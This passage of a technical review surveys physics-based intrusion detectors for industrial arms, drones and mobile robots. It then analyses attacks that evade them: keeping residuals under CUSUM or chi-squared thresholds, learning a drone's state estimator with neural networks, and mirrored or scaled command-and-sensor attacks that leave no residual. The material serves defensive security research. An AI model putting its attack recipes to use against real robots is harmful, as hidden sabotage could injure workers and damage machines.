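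De Luca and Mattone found a way round this in 2003, when they were looking for failed motors. De Luca, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2006), in *Collision detection and safe reaction with the DLR-III lightweight manipulator arm*, used the idea to detect collisions with nothing but the arm's own sensors. Their method tracks the arm's generalized momentum, p = B(q)q̇, which requires only the speed. Momentum changes at a rate equal to the total torque on the arm. The momentum observer therefore adds up all the torques that the model accounts for and compares the sum with the momentum the arm really has. For one joint:

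r(t) = K [p(t) − p(0) − ∫ (τ − gravity − friction + r) dt]

K is a positive number, the gain, and the integral runs from the start to the present. With several joints, the integral gains a term for their effect on one another, and each joint gets its own residual. As De Luca shows in *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, a correct model gives

rate of change of r = K(τₑ − r)

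where τₑ is any torque that the model does not account for. The residual moves towards τₑ and settles there, so it is an estimate of the unexplained torque in newton-metres. With K = 50 per second, the value in De Luca's experiments, a sudden push of 10 N·m produces a residual of 6.3 N·m after 20 milliseconds and 9.5 N·m after 60. It crosses a threshold of 5 N·m after 14 milliseconds. The encoder errors that ruined the acceleration estimate now cause noise of only about 2 N·m.

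A higher gain shortens the delay but amplifies the noise. In extreme cases, the robot reacts to contacts that never happened, according to *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025). The paper adds inertial sensors to ease this trade-off.

The observer can detect problems that don't show in the robot's motion. De Luca cut a motor's power by 10% for 0.3 seconds while a small two-link robot was holding a position. The joint angles looked normal because the controller compensated, but the missing torque appeared in the residual. The residual was noisy, so he required it to stay above the threshold for 20 milliseconds before counting it as a fault. Haddadin and colleagues report that commercial arms such as the KUKA iiwa, the Franka Emika and the ABB YuMi have used these methods.

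### One residual, several causes

The observer estimates the sum of everything the model leaves out. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) splits the estimated force into the collision force and "all other disturbance sources".

Suppose the link from the example is holding still in a horizontal position, and the residual is −9.8 N·m. Any of three causes could produce this same residual. The gripper may be holding a 1 kg part whose mass nobody entered in the robot's payload setting. A person may be pressing down on the tip with a force of 9.8 N. Or an attacker may be subtracting 9.8 N·m from every torque command before it reaches the motor, while the controller commands more torque to hold the arm up.

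The residual's pattern over time and across joints offers some clues to its cause. The residual from a forgotten payload appears when the gripper closes and shrinks as the arm swings down. *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) explains that a collision affects only the joints between the base and the point of contact, so a blow to the third link leaves the residuals of joints four to six near zero. A false torque command to the fifth joint alone would affect only that joint's residual, which few collisions would do. But an attacker who can alter the commands to several joints could imitate a payload or a push.

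Haddadin and colleagues treat classifying a contact as a separate step that depends on context, such as the task and what people nearby are doing. Where people touch the robot as part of their work, a security monitor needs this step, because without it every touch would start an investigation.

### The observer as an attack detector

Longari, Jannone and colleagues (2025), in *Janus*, turned the momentum observer into an attack detector that runs in a protected part of the arm's own controller. They simulated an arm with two 50 kg links, each 1 m long, which traced a straight line, a triangle, a square and an S-shape. They ran 14 attacks on each path, and the basic version of the detector raised an alarm in 47 of the 56 runs. Five of the attacks show the range:

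| Attack | Paths with an alarm | Delay | Largest deviation before the alarm or the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to position readings | 4 of 4 | 0.01–0.02 s | 0.2 mm |
| Position readings shifted by 0.25 rad | 4 of 4 | 0.01 s | 0.2 mm |
| Motor torque held at 30 N·m | 4 of 4 | 0.15–0.27 s | 22 mm |
| Speed-control gains changed by a factor of five | 2 of 4 | 0.07 s | 5 mm |
| Slowly growing shift in position readings | 1 of 4 | 2.57 s | 140 mm |

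Sudden changes are easy to detect because the controller responds to them with bursts of torque. A slowly growing shift produces only a small, constant residual, proportional to its growth rate. A faster version of that attack moved the arm 281 mm off the straight line without raising an alarm. A score that accumulates the squared residual over the whole movement caught three of the nine attacks that the basic check missed.

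None of the attack-free runs caused a false alarm, but Longari and colleagues had set the thresholds to ensure this, so it is not evidence of a low false-alarm rate. They also calculated residuals from torque recordings of a real arm with six motors. These residuals were about a thousand times smaller than the thresholds, but the comparison is hard to interpret for two reasons. The thresholds came from a different, simulated arm, and the residuals were over a million times smaller than the torque errors that produced them, although the observer's output should settle near the torque error itself.

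### Comparing one cycle with the next

If an arm repeats the same task, a monitor can compare the arm's path in each cycle with the programmed path, provided it has a copy of the program that the attacker can't change. It can instead compare each cycle with recordings of earlier ones, which also capture the small ways a real arm departs from its program.

Avanzi, Longari and colleagues (2023), in *Task Aware Intrusion Detection for Industrial Robots*, chose recordings. Their model predicts each joint angle y from the previous sample and from the same moment one cycle earlier:

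y(t) = c + a·y(t − 1) + b·y(t − s)

s is the number of samples in a cycle, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. A cycle rarely lasts a whole number of samples, so a single recording played on repeat would gradually fall out of sync with the robot. To avoid this, the researchers refit the model to the last five cycles after every cycle.

They tested it on a real ABB IRB 140 that moved objects along a path of about half a metre. After 120 normal cycles, they shifted the point where the arm put the object down:

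| Shift | Attacked cycles detected | False alarms in normal cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 2 of 4 | 15 of 114 |
| 2 mm | 2 of 4 | 0 of 113 |
| 5 mm | 4 of 4 | 2 of 114 |

In simulation, the same method detected every attacked cycle without a false alarm, so the errors come from the small irregularities of a real machine. Slow sampling probably made the errors worse. The controller could log only ten samples a second, and an arm moving at 200 mm/s covers 20 mm between samples. A timing error of a hundredth of a second looks like a 2 mm error along the path.

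Comparing whole cycles can also detect attacks that leave the path unchanged. A welding robot that moves too fast makes weak welds even if it follows the right line. Avanzi and colleagues raised the arm's speed by 0.1 mm/s every five cycles, so that the model would learn each new speed as normal when it was refitted. The monitor raised the alarm after 90 cycles, when the arm was 1.8 mm/s (about 1%) too fast. It could detect the change because the researchers had measured the cycle length only at the start. An older detector by Narayanan and Bobba, which checks only positions, did no better than chance against this attack. In another test, the arm covered a surface with two patterns, three times each, as if it were painting. When an attack made it repeat one pattern twice and the other four times, the monitor detected all four attacked cycles and raised one false alarm in 110 normal ones.

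All of these checks depend on the arm repeating the same task. A new program makes the recordings useless, and Longari and colleagues say that most earlier detectors for robot controllers need recalibration whenever the task changes. Changing the parts the arm works on also causes trouble, because the arm may then legitimately need to take a different path. Avanzi and colleagues tested a simple case in which an outside signal decided at random which of two paths the arm followed. They had to replace the cycle model with an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, and gave it the signal along with the joint angles. On the real robot, it flagged 91% of the attacked samples and 0.4% of the normal ones, which at ten samples a second means a false alarm about every 23 seconds.

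Human contact also disrupts the expected pattern, because if a person makes a collaborative arm pause for a second, every later sample in that cycle is a second late. The monitor could realign the recording after each pause, but then an attacker could disguise a slowdown as a series of pauses.

An attacker can also replay the joint readings of a good cycle while the arm does something else. Avanzi and colleagues assume that the attacker may have taken over the whole controller, yet they logged their data inside it. They recommend that factories use a separate device wired directly to the joint sensors.

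### A camera above the work cell

*ViSTR-GP* obtains the joint angles from an overhead camera that the robot's controller cannot influence. To hide a false movement, an attacker would have to falsify the video as well as the joint readings.

The method begins with a person who clicks on the arm in a single image. A tracking program then separates the arm from the background in every later frame. This gives a grid X of 480 by 640 pixels that shows only the arm, and a simple formula turns it into six estimated joint angles:

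â = HXw

H is a matrix with one row of 480 weights for each joint, and w is a list of 640 weights that all joints share. Together they contain 3,520 weights, few enough to fit from ten recorded cycles, whereas a separate weight for every pixel and joint would require 1.8 million.

The estimates were off by 2.1° on average, compared with 5.0° for a small neural network that used the same images. Most of the error repeats, because the arm makes the same movement in every cycle and the estimate is wrong by roughly the same amount at the same moment each time. Aftabi and colleagues therefore average the mismatch between camera and encoders at each moment over the ten normal cycles and subtract that average from later mismatches. Without this correction, the estimates would seem far too coarse to reveal a gripper that is 2 mm too low, since 2.1° amounts to 18 mm half a metre from the joint.

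The remaining mismatch is described by a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which values close together in time tend to be similar. The model also allows for some joints' errors rising and falling together. For each new frame, it predicts the mismatch and its uncertainty, and the monitor applies the chi-squared test to the difference between the actual and predicted mismatch. With six joint angles and a false-alarm probability of 0.5% per frame, the threshold is 18.5. The published measures of fit imply that the expected range of mismatches for each joint was nearly three times narrower with the Gaussian process than with a model that treated every frame as independent.

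The test robot was one of five Yaskawa arms on a laboratory assembly line at the University of South Carolina. It assembled and took apart a model rocket whose four parts had a tolerance of 2 mm. In the attacks, the gripper went 0.2, 0.5, 1 or 5 cm too low while the monitor received joint readings from a normal cycle. Each attack ran three times, with three attacked cycles per run.

*ViSTR-GP* raised alarms sooner and more often than three simpler versions at every attack size. With the two smallest shifts, frequent alarms began almost immediately. Aftabi and colleagues present the alarm frequencies and delays only as bar charts, without numerical values. Their alarm frequency is the share of frames flagged during an attack, not the share of attacks detected.

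A false-alarm rate of 0.5% per frame would be a problem in a factory, because a cycle lasts about 634 frames, or 21 seconds, and would produce about three false alarms. The real rate could be higher, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same ten cycles they used to fit the model. A rule that accumulates evidence over many frames, such as CUSUM, would probably help, and Aftabi and colleagues list the lack of one as a limitation. Small timing differences between the replayed readings and the real movement may also have contributed to some of the early alarms, since an arm that ends its movement 2 mm too low should look almost normal at the start of the cycle.

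The camera must not move, and nothing may block its view for long. The method learns the normal mismatch for one task on one robot, so a new program requires new recordings, as with other cycle comparisons.

### Power draw and sound

A motor's power consumption is another signal that an attacker can't easily replay. The mechanical power at a joint is its torque times its speed. At 0.5 rad/s, the link in the earlier example needs about 18 W, or 23 W with the extra weight, and the motor also loses some power as heat. Pu, He and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting replay attacks against industrial robots via power fingerprinting*, put a meter in the robot's power line. Their system compares the meter's readings with the power that the reported movements should consume. In more than 2,000 cycles on arms from ABB, KUKA and Universal Robots, it detected an average of 96.5% of replay attacks, with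 a delay of 0.1 seconds.

This method does not depend on the task, unlike a cycle comparison. Longari and colleagues call it the only earlier detector of controller attacks with that advantage, but they object that Pu and colleagues tested it only against large deviations. Placing a part 2 mm lower barely changes the power an arm uses, so the camera is probably better suited to detecting subtle sabotage.

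Checking an arm by sound requires even less equipment. In *WaveVerif*, Erdogan, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) placed a smartphone 30 cm to 1 m from a small desktop arm and trained four kinds of classifier to recognise its movements from motor noise. Under baseline conditions, all four identified individual movements with at least 80% accuracy. They could also recognise whole tasks such as packing.

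At 80% accuracy, one movement in five appears to be wrong when nothing is. The classifiers distinguish types of movement, such as motion along different axes, but not differences of millimetres. Sound could confirm that an arm is packing boxes, as its log records, but not that it is packing them correctly. The tests used an arm less than 30 cm tall at a desk, and recognising movements by sound would be much harder in a factory hall with dozens of machines.

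### Learned models and equations

*ViSTR-GP* is probably the strongest learned detector for industrial arms of 2025, and it contains no equations of motion. The main argument for learning is that equations describe friction badly. Longari and colleagues simulated friction with a formula that depends only on the joint's speed, but real friction also varies with temperature, load and the condition of the gears. Their observer leaves friction out of its model, so friction adds to the residual and the threshold has to be higher. A model fitted to recordings includes whatever friction the arm had at the time, without needing a formula.

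A gearbox that loosens over a year makes old recordings as inaccurate as old equations, so wear is a weaker argument for learned models than it may seem. Regular refitting solves this, but it also gives a patient attacker a way to train the model on bad behaviour, as Avanzi and colleagues attempted with their speed attack. Data can also improve the equations. When nothing is touching the arm and the rest of the model is accurate, the momentum observer's residual is mostly friction. De Luca describes a medical robot that used this residual to correct for friction while it moved.

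Quinonez and colleagues objected to learned models for drones because such a model may predict motion no real machine could make and give alarms nobody can explain. The same objections apply to industrial arms. The formula HXw can return an angle that the joint cannot reach, for instance if the tracking program mistakes a passing trolley for part of the arm. Longari and colleagues say that the power-based detector explains little or nothing about the anomalies it finds. By contrast, a torque residual of 10 N·m at the second joint gives a technician something to check, such as the payload setting or the gearbox. *ViSTR-GP* partly answers the objection about unexplained alarms, since it reports a mismatch in degrees for each joint.

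Detectors trained on examples of attacks also tend to recognise only the kinds of attack in their training data, as Aftabi and colleagues point out. *ViSTR-GP* and the cycle model avoid this by learning only normal operation.

The equations hold for any program, so they are the better choice for an arm that changes tasks every day. A camera with a learned model can detect much smaller deviations in the path when an arm repeats one cycle for months. The two methods can also be combined. Aftabi and colleagues suggest using a measurement such as motor current alongside the camera, so that an attacker would have to falsify both.

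## Attacks that keep the mismatch below the threshold

A monitor treats every residual below its threshold as normal, whatever caused it. Engineers need this tolerance because wind, friction, sensor noise and worn motors make even a healthy robot stray from its model, but an attacker can exploit it. If a drone's monitor ignores the tilt that a strong gust causes, it also ignores false readings that cause the same tilt. Such a stealthy attack can't flip the drone over, but it can last for the whole flight and, unlike a gust, push in the same direction all the time.

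### The most that CUSUM lets through

For CUSUM, this room has an exact limit. Since the running sum S loses at most the allowance b at each sample, after N samples it is at least as large as the sum of the residuals' sizes minus Nb. If S started at zero and never exceeded the threshold τ, then

|r(1)| + … + |r(N)| ≤ τ + Nb

An attacker who knows b and τ can reach this limit by raising S to τ and then holding the residual at b. With the earlier settings of b = 0.5 and τ = 3, a first residual of 3.5 raises S to 3, which does not exceed the threshold. Residuals of 0.5 then keep S at 3 indefinitely.

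| Samples | Largest hidden sum of residuals | Average per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 53 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 503 | 0.503 |

An attacker can use up the threshold τ only once but can use the allowance b at every sample. Raising τ to reduce false alarms therefore helps a patient attacker very little, whereas raising b to cope with windy weather helps the attacker much more.

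Murguia and Ruths derived the attack for a CUSUM that adds up the chi-squared score z, and compared this CUSUM with a test on single samples. Against the single-sample test, the attacker can hold z at the threshold. Because z is a squared residual, the limit on the lasting error is then √(threshold/b) times as large as with CUSUM. With two readings, b just above 2 and a false-alarm probability of 1% per sample, this factor is 2.1. At 10%, it is 1.5.

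These worst-case attacks assume an attacker who knows the dynamics model, the filter and the commands, and who can read and falsify every sensor. Tunga and colleagues use such attacks as a benchmark because they show the most lasting damage possible without an alarm. To use up τ exactly, the attacker must also know the value of S just before the attack, which the robot never sends over its network. Murguia and Ruths count this as an advantage of CUSUM. The advantage is small, because a residual no larger than b never raises S, so an attacker who skips the first jump and stays at b doesn't need to know its value.

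Residuals held at b all lie on one side of zero, whereas normal residuals scatter on both sides. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* adds a test for this pattern. The attacker's best remaining option is to push to the limit as often as possible and fill the gaps with tiny residuals of the opposite sign. If half the residuals have to be tiny, the average push under a single-sample limit falls by about half. The extra test probably helps CUSUM less, because each tiny residual lowers S and allows a larger one afterwards.

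### When the error stops growing

A hidden residual does harm because the Kalman filter uses it to correct its estimate of the robot's state, and the controller acts on that estimate. In the attack that Murguia and Ruths analyse, the attacker replaces the honest residual with a chosen one, so the filter stops correcting its own errors. For a single quantity, the error e that the attack adds to the estimate then follows

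e' = fe + d

where d is the push from each hidden residual and f is the fraction of an error that remains after one step if nothing corrects it. With a push of 1 mm per sample, the error grows like this:

| f | After 10 samples | After 50 samples | After 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.05 | 13 mm | 209 mm | 2.6 m |

If f is below 1, the error levels off at d/(1 − f). Many industrial processes work this way. A warm tank, for example, loses its extra heat by itself. For a robot's position, f is usually 1. Nothing in the mechanics pulls a displaced cart back to where it was, so every hidden push adds to the previous ones. For a robot that balances on two wheels, f is above 1 because a small lean makes it lean further.

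*Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) proves that if a linear system is unstable by itself, an attacker can drive it arbitrarily far from its normal state and remain hidden, even if its controller stabilizes it. The attacker needs to know the matrices A and C but not the robot's current state or commands. The attack can start very small because the instability amplifies it. At 5% growth per step, an error of 1 mm becomes 13 cm after 100 steps.

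Feedback can limit the drift only if an uncompromised sensor measures the drifting quantity. Jovanov and Pajic (2017) show more generally, in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, that the hidden error can grow without limit if some error in the state does not fade by itself and only compromised sensors can measure it.

A robot can easily meet this condition. Suppose the cart has a position sensor and a speed sensor, and the attacker controls only the position sensor. A cart standing one metre from its reported position has the same speed as one standing in the right place, so the speed sensor can't reveal the offset. If the attacker shifts the reported position by a further 1 mm each sample, the residuals show each shift but not the total offset. A second, uncompromised position sensor would reveal the total once it exceeded that sensor's tolerance.

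Jovanov and Pajic also show that the trustworthy readings can be intermittent. They considered networks too slow to authenticate every message. In the basic version of CAN, a network common in cars, a message carries only 64 bits of data, which leaves little space for an authentication code. Their system therefore authenticates only some messages. Even if the attacker controls the links from all the sensors and knows which messages the system will authenticate, either the error stays bounded or the attack becomes detectable. In three automotive case studies, authenticating fewer than 10% of messages was enough for satisfactory control.

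The bound does not apply to false GPS signals, because the receiver will sign a false position as readily as a true one.

### Two centimetres or a hundred metres

*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* presents RIDS, a monitor for a small two-wheeled robot, and argues that stealthy attacks do little harm. Errors escape detection if they are under 0.02 m in position or 0.006 m/s in wheel speed, and the paper argues that the controller keeps errors this small from accumulating.

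The argument depends on the controller steering the robot back when it drifts off course. A speed error of 0.006 m/s is about 12% of the robot's normal speed, and without correction it could add up to 36 cm in a minute. The test robot had motion-capture cameras and a laser scanner, which both measure its position in the room. The controller will correct the drift as long as it uses readings from at least one of them that the attacker hasn't altered. If only the wheel encoders' readings were unaltered, the argument would be much weaker, because encoders measure how far the wheels have turned and not where the robot is.

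Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) reached a far more pessimistic conclusion in *Out of Control*. They attacked drones and rovers protected by a control-invariant monitor like that of Choi and colleagues, a monitor based on an extended Kalman filter, or both. Their attacker could replace parts of the vehicle's software but had no administrator rights and did not know the vehicle's physical specifications. Recordings from five to seven missions were enough to learn the parameters of an accurate model.

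The attacks worked without a large, obvious change. On a 50 m mission, a real drone ended up an average of 11 m off course without triggering the control-invariant monitor, and 8 m off course without triggering the Kalman filter monitor. In simulation, a drone strayed more than 100 m on a 5 km mission. Another attack intermittently delayed the processing of sensor readings and lengthened a rover's mission by more than 50%.

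The monitors were especially weak when a drone changed operating modes. When a real drone switched to landing, the model's prediction of its roll angle was wrong by up to 11 degrees. A fixed threshold has to allow for that error to avoid a false alarm at every landing. The researchers used this margin to make a drone ignore a landing command and keep climbing, and they crashed simulated drones during landing.

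*Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Dash, 2020) extended the tests to eight vehicles, three of them real, with three kinds of autopilot software. The largest deviation on the simulated 5 km mission rose to 160 m when the attack affected both position control and attitude control, which keeps the drone at the right angle. A real 150-gram drone crashed in four of five attacks during landing, and one weighing nearly 2 kg crashed in two of five.

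Dash and colleagues' 2019 figures show a drift of 30 m on a 100 m mission and just over 100 m on a 5 km mission. The drift was only three or four times larger over fifty times the distance, although they describe it as almost proportional to distance. The drone's navigation probably corrected much of the drift along the way.

The two teams' findings are compatible. RIDS allows an error of only 2 cm because its position sensors are precise, and its designers assume that at least one sensor remains uncompromised. Dash and colleagues' monitors had to allow large errors in the vehicle's angles, and the attacker's code could alter readings inside the vehicle before the controller used them. When Dash and colleagues simulated a drone with a much tighter threshold, taken from a commercial model, the deviation on a 50-metre mission fell to 4 m. They suggest using separate thresholds for steady flight,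 take-off and landing, and varying the length of the monitoring window, but they tested neither.

The robot's task also determines how much a hidden error matters. A 2 cm shift is harmless to a robot crossing a room, but it is ten times the tolerance of the model rocket parts in the *ViSTR-GP* experiment.

### Attacks that learn the state estimator

An attacker does not need to fit a dynamics model. In *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, Kim, Narendran and colleagues attacked a drone's state estimator, the program that calculates the drone's position and speed from sensor readings. They trained one neural network to imitate the estimator using only its inputs and outputs. They then used the imitation to train a second network to find false position readings that would mislead the estimator without producing large residuals.

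They argue that safety engineering makes this possible. Engineers want an estimator to be predictable, so that a small change in its input causes only a limited change in its output. Functions with this property are also easier for a neural network to learn. The discovery may matter little for PX4, the autopilot in the tests, because its source code is already public. It matters more for commercial autopilots whose makers rely on keeping the code secret.

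The attacker still needs considerable access, because their software must run on the drone, observe the estimator's inputs and alter one sensor's readings before they reach the estimator. Kim and colleagues did not consider attacks by radio or sound.

They simulated three missions and compared two versions of the attack with a simpler attack that slowly increased a false position offset. One version pushed the drone in a chosen direction, while the other only stopped the estimator from correcting its errors. The table shows average deviations over ten runs, measured up to the first alarm if there was one.

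| Mission | Push in a chosen direction | Corrections blocked | Slowly growing offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying in circles | 23.8 m, no alarms | 77.1 m, alarms in some runs | 0.11 m, alarms in some runs |
| Flying a triangle | 11.1 m, no alarms | 3.6 m, no alarms | 0.09 m, alarms in some runs |
| Hovering | 9.5 m, alarms in some runs | 17.7 m, alarms in some runs | Some runs detected from the start |

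The alarms came from a strict detector that Kim and colleagues added. PX4's standard check never raised an alarm, even when a hovering drone was 289 m out of position.

The strict detector accepted only the middle 95% of normal residuals, after the researchers had removed outliers, so a flight with no attack would set it off about once in every 20 samples. The successful attacks never set it off during a whole mission, so their residuals were smaller than those of a healthy drone. A monitor that also flagged unusually small residuals might have caught these attacks, but Kim and colleagues did not test one.

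Wind let the attacker do more without being detected. In a steady simulated wind, the drone moved upwind, although the researchers had expected it to drift downwind. It was already leaning into the wind when the attack began, and the false readings kept the controller from detecting that it had leaned too far.

The researchers also attacked a real drone indoors, after training their networks on 155 flights totalling about an hour. The drone strayed about 1 m before they had to shut it down near a safety net. It got its position from motion-capture cameras accurate to centimetres, but this precision did not prevent an attack that altered the readings in software.

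A test against SAVIOR, the nonlinear drone monitor, is much less convincing. Kim and colleagues report up to 2.5 m more position error than in normal flight. But SAVIOR was written for a drone that is no longer sold, and their adaptation to a newer version of PX4 was unstable. It raised alarms during normal take-off and could crash the autopilot, so they tested only the first moments of hovering at 1 m. They also replaced SAVIOR's CUSUM with a limit on single residuals. They call this limit stricter, but it misses small, persistent residuals that CUSUM catches. The test suggests that attackers can learn SAVIOR's filter too, but it provides little evidence of how well the original monitor would resist them.

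### Why an arm's monitor misses a constant sensor error

Industrial arms have a similar weakness, partly because of a common way to control them. Gualandi and Papadopoulos start from the same equation of motion as the torque check:

B(q)q̈ + ν(q, q̇) = τ

Here τ is the motor torque again, not a threshold. The inertia B and the other forces ν change with the arm's pose, which makes the arm awkward to control. Many controllers therefore calculate these effects and cancel them by choosing the torque

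τ = B(q)u + ν(q, q̇)

where u is the acceleration the controller wants. If the model is correct, the equation reduces to q̈ = u. Each joint now behaves like the cart without friction. Acceleration adds up to speed and speed adds up to angle, so engineers call the joint a double integrator. One simple controller then works in every pose.

The cancellation also removes the evidence that distinguishes one angle from another. Suppose a joint is at rest at 0.50 rad when an attacker adds 0.10 rad to its sensor reading. The monitor predicts 0.50 rad and receives 0.60 rad, so the first residual is 0.10 rad. The filter then moves its estimate towards the reading. If it removes 30% of the difference at each sample, the residual falls to 0.07 rad, then 0.049 rad, and after ten samples to less than 0.003 rad.

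From then on, the reading matches the estimate. Both start at 0.60 rad, and q̈ = u holds for a joint at rest there just as it does for one at rest at 0.50 rad. The controller's target is still 0.50 rad, so it moves the real joint to 0.40 rad. The filter also receives the command, so it predicts this movement correctly. On an arm with a 3 m reach, a false shift of 0.10 rad at the base moves the outstretched hand by about 30 cm.

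A constant sensor error is therefore visible only at its onset, and an attacker can hide the onset by introducing the error in small steps. Gualandi and Papadopoulos cite Tosun and colleagues, who found that this weakness affects every linear estimator for such systems. For other systems, a better-tuned filter can help. In *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Dong and Teixeira (2026) choose the filter's correction strength to make the least detectable constant errors easier to detect, and demonstrate the method on a thermal system. They also prove that the ordinary Kalman filter is already the best choice at the moment an attack begins, whichever sensors the attacker controls. On an arm with cancelled dynamics, a constant error can be detected only at that moment, so retuning the filter helps little.

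### Slowing the arm as suspicion grows

Gualandi and Papadopoulos simulated the attack on a six-joint arm that moves in a plane, with links totalling 3 m. The arm was meant to hold its hand still. The attacker knew everything about the arm and its defences but could falsify only the joint readings, and tried to move the hand to a point about 3.6 m away.

| | No defence | Passive test | Passive test and command scaling |
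|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation from the task | 3.58 m | 3.68 m | 1.5 m |
| Root-mean-square deviation from the task | 2.22 m | 2.20 m | 0.82 m |
| Largest deviation from the attacker's planned path | 0.05 m | 0.28 m | 2.21 m |

The passive test, the chi-squared test over 100 samples, never raised an alarm, and the hand still reached the attacker's target, though along a slightly less accurate path. The test's threshold allows a false alarm about every 50 minutes, not every 0.95 years as the paper states. A threshold that allowed only one false alarm a year on average would be higher, so the attacker could cause a slightly larger mismatch without being detected.

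The new defence, command scaling, adds a second prediction that starts from the filter's estimate and then uses only the commands, not the sensor readings. False readings gradually pull the filter's estimate away from this prediction, even if each residual is small. A score measures this gap relative to the gap that noise alone would cause, and the controller reduces the requested acceleration as the score rises. The score averages 12 in normal operation. With the published settings, the controller keeps 99.9% of the requested acceleration at a score of 51, about 80% at 100, 38% at 120 and almost none at 150.

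Larger false readings raise the score and weaken the arm's response, while smaller ones move the arm less, so either choice limits the attacker. In the simulation, the score levelled off at a value where the arm barely accelerated.

A gradual response also means that false alarms do little harm. Noise alone should reduce a command by more than 0.1% in only one sample in a million, and nobody would notice such a reduction. The controller scales down only the acceleration it requests and still compensates fully for gravity, so the arm slows without dropping.

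A deviation of 1.5 m is still dangerous, since it is half the arm's reach and enough to hit a nearby person or machine. The simulated attacker chose the best false reading one step at a time, and an attacker who planned further ahead might cause a larger deviation.

Like the cart's prediction, the sensor-free prediction drifts, so the controller has to restart it regularly from the filter's estimate. A restart during an attack would adopt the false position as the new starting point, bring the score back down and restore the arm's full acceleration. In the simulation, the attack began at a restart and apparently no other restart followed.

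In another respect, the simulation may make the attack look too easy. Its controller appears to cancel the arm's dynamics perfectly throughout. A real controller would calculate gravity from the false joint angles and cancel the wrong amount. For the 6 kg link in the torque example, raised to 45 degrees, a false shift of 0.10 rad changes the calculated gravity torque by about 2 N·m. The error would last as long as the shift, so a sensitive torque check might detect an attack that a check of the joint readings alone would miss.

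## Attacks that leave no mismatch to detect

A stealthy attack changes the residual but keeps it below the threshold. An attacker who can alter both the commands sent to a robot and the readings sent back can sometimes leave the residual unchanged. Control engineers call such an attack perfectly undetectable, because the monitor receives exactly what it would in normal operation. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, since the residual contains only the usual noise.

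### A cart in a mirror

Suppose the cart is at rest at the 2.000 m mark, and the controller commands an acceleration of 0.50 m/s² to the right. An attacker reverses the sign of every command, so the cart accelerates to the left. The attacker also mirrors every reported position around the 2.000 m mark, so a cart 10 cm to the left of the mark appears 10 cm to the right of it.

| Time (s) | Predicted position (m) | Reported position (m) | True position (m) |
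|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 2.225 | 2.225 | 1.775 |
| 2 | 2.950 | 2.950 | 1.050 |

After two seconds the cart is 1.90 m from its reported position, but the residual is zero. Sensor noise doesn't expose the attack either, because random errors are as likely to be positive as negative, and reversing their signs doesn't change their distribution.

The attack works because the cart's equations of motion still hold when its position (measured from its starting point), velocity and acceleration all change sign. Friction preserves this symmetry because it opposes motion equally in both directions.

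Gravity can make this attack detectable. On a track that rises to the right at 5 degrees, the controller has to command 0.86 m/s² to hold the cart still. If an attacker reverses that command, the cart accelerates downhill at 1.71 m/s². The mirrored reports show it accelerating uphill when the model predicts no movement, and the residual reaches 0.77 m within a second. A known obstacle can also reveal the attack. If a wall stops the cart at the 1 m mark, the reports show it stopping at the 3 m mark, where nothing is in its way.

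Neither gives complete protection. An attacker who knows the slope could correct for gravity, and one who knows about the wall could end the attack before the cart reaches it. But the attacker then needs to know much more about the robot and its surroundings.

The mismatch also depends on when the attack begins. If the cart is already moving right at 1.00 m/s at that moment, the mirrored reports show it moving left, and the first report is 0.20 m from the predicted position.

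### Three conditions and a smiley face

Ueda and Blevins (2024), in *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Remote Manipulator*, worked out when such an attack is possible on an industrial arm whose remote controller sends a speed command to each joint. The attacker must control both channels, and three conditions must hold:

- The change to the readings exactly undoes the change to the commands. If the joints move four times as far as they should, the reported movement has to shrink to a quarter.
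- The altered readings show the arm's true pose at the start, so the attacker has to know that pose.
- The attacker adds no constant to the speed commands, because a healthy joint doesn't drift when its commanded speed is zero.

The attacker does not need to know how the controller works or what path it is following.

Ueda and Blevins tested this on a six-joint FANUC arm drawing a smiley face. A detector compared the reported movement with the commands and estimated whether anything was scaling them.

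| Run | What happened to the joint movements | Average error reported to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | 1.7 mm |
| Detectable attack | Commands cut to a quarter, no matching change to the readings | 2.3 mm |
| Scaling | Four times as large | 1.7 mm |
| Reflection | Reversed | 1.7 mm |
| Shearing | Commands for neighbouring joints mixed together | 1.7 mm |

In the detectable attack, the detector found the scaling factor and the controller corrected for it, so the arm still drew the face correctly. In the other three attacks, the arm drew a distorted face while the readings showed an undistorted one. Shearing has the same effect as rerouting the wires between the controller and the joints.

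The attacker still faces physical limits. An arm that moves four times as far as planned can leave its workspace or reach a singularity (a pose in which it can't move in some direction), and either could trigger a fault. The attack also depends on the joints behaving as simple, independent units. Many arms achieve this by cancelling their own dynamics. This cancellation hid constant sensor errors in Gualandi and Papadopoulos's simulation, and Ueda and Blevins warn that it creates a security vulnerability.

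### Turning the wrong way

A two-wheeled robot has fewer symmetries, because its direction of travel depends on its heading θ:

rate of change of x = v cos θ

rate of change of y = v sin θ

rate of change of θ = ω

In *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation*, Ueda and Kwon (2024) considered attacks that multiply signals by fixed factors and add constants. They proved that such an attacker can scale the forward speed v, reverse the turn rate ω, or do both without being detected. Scaling the turns does not work, because if a robot turns 90 degrees instead of 45 and then drives on, its path cannot be enlarged or shrunk to match the planned one.

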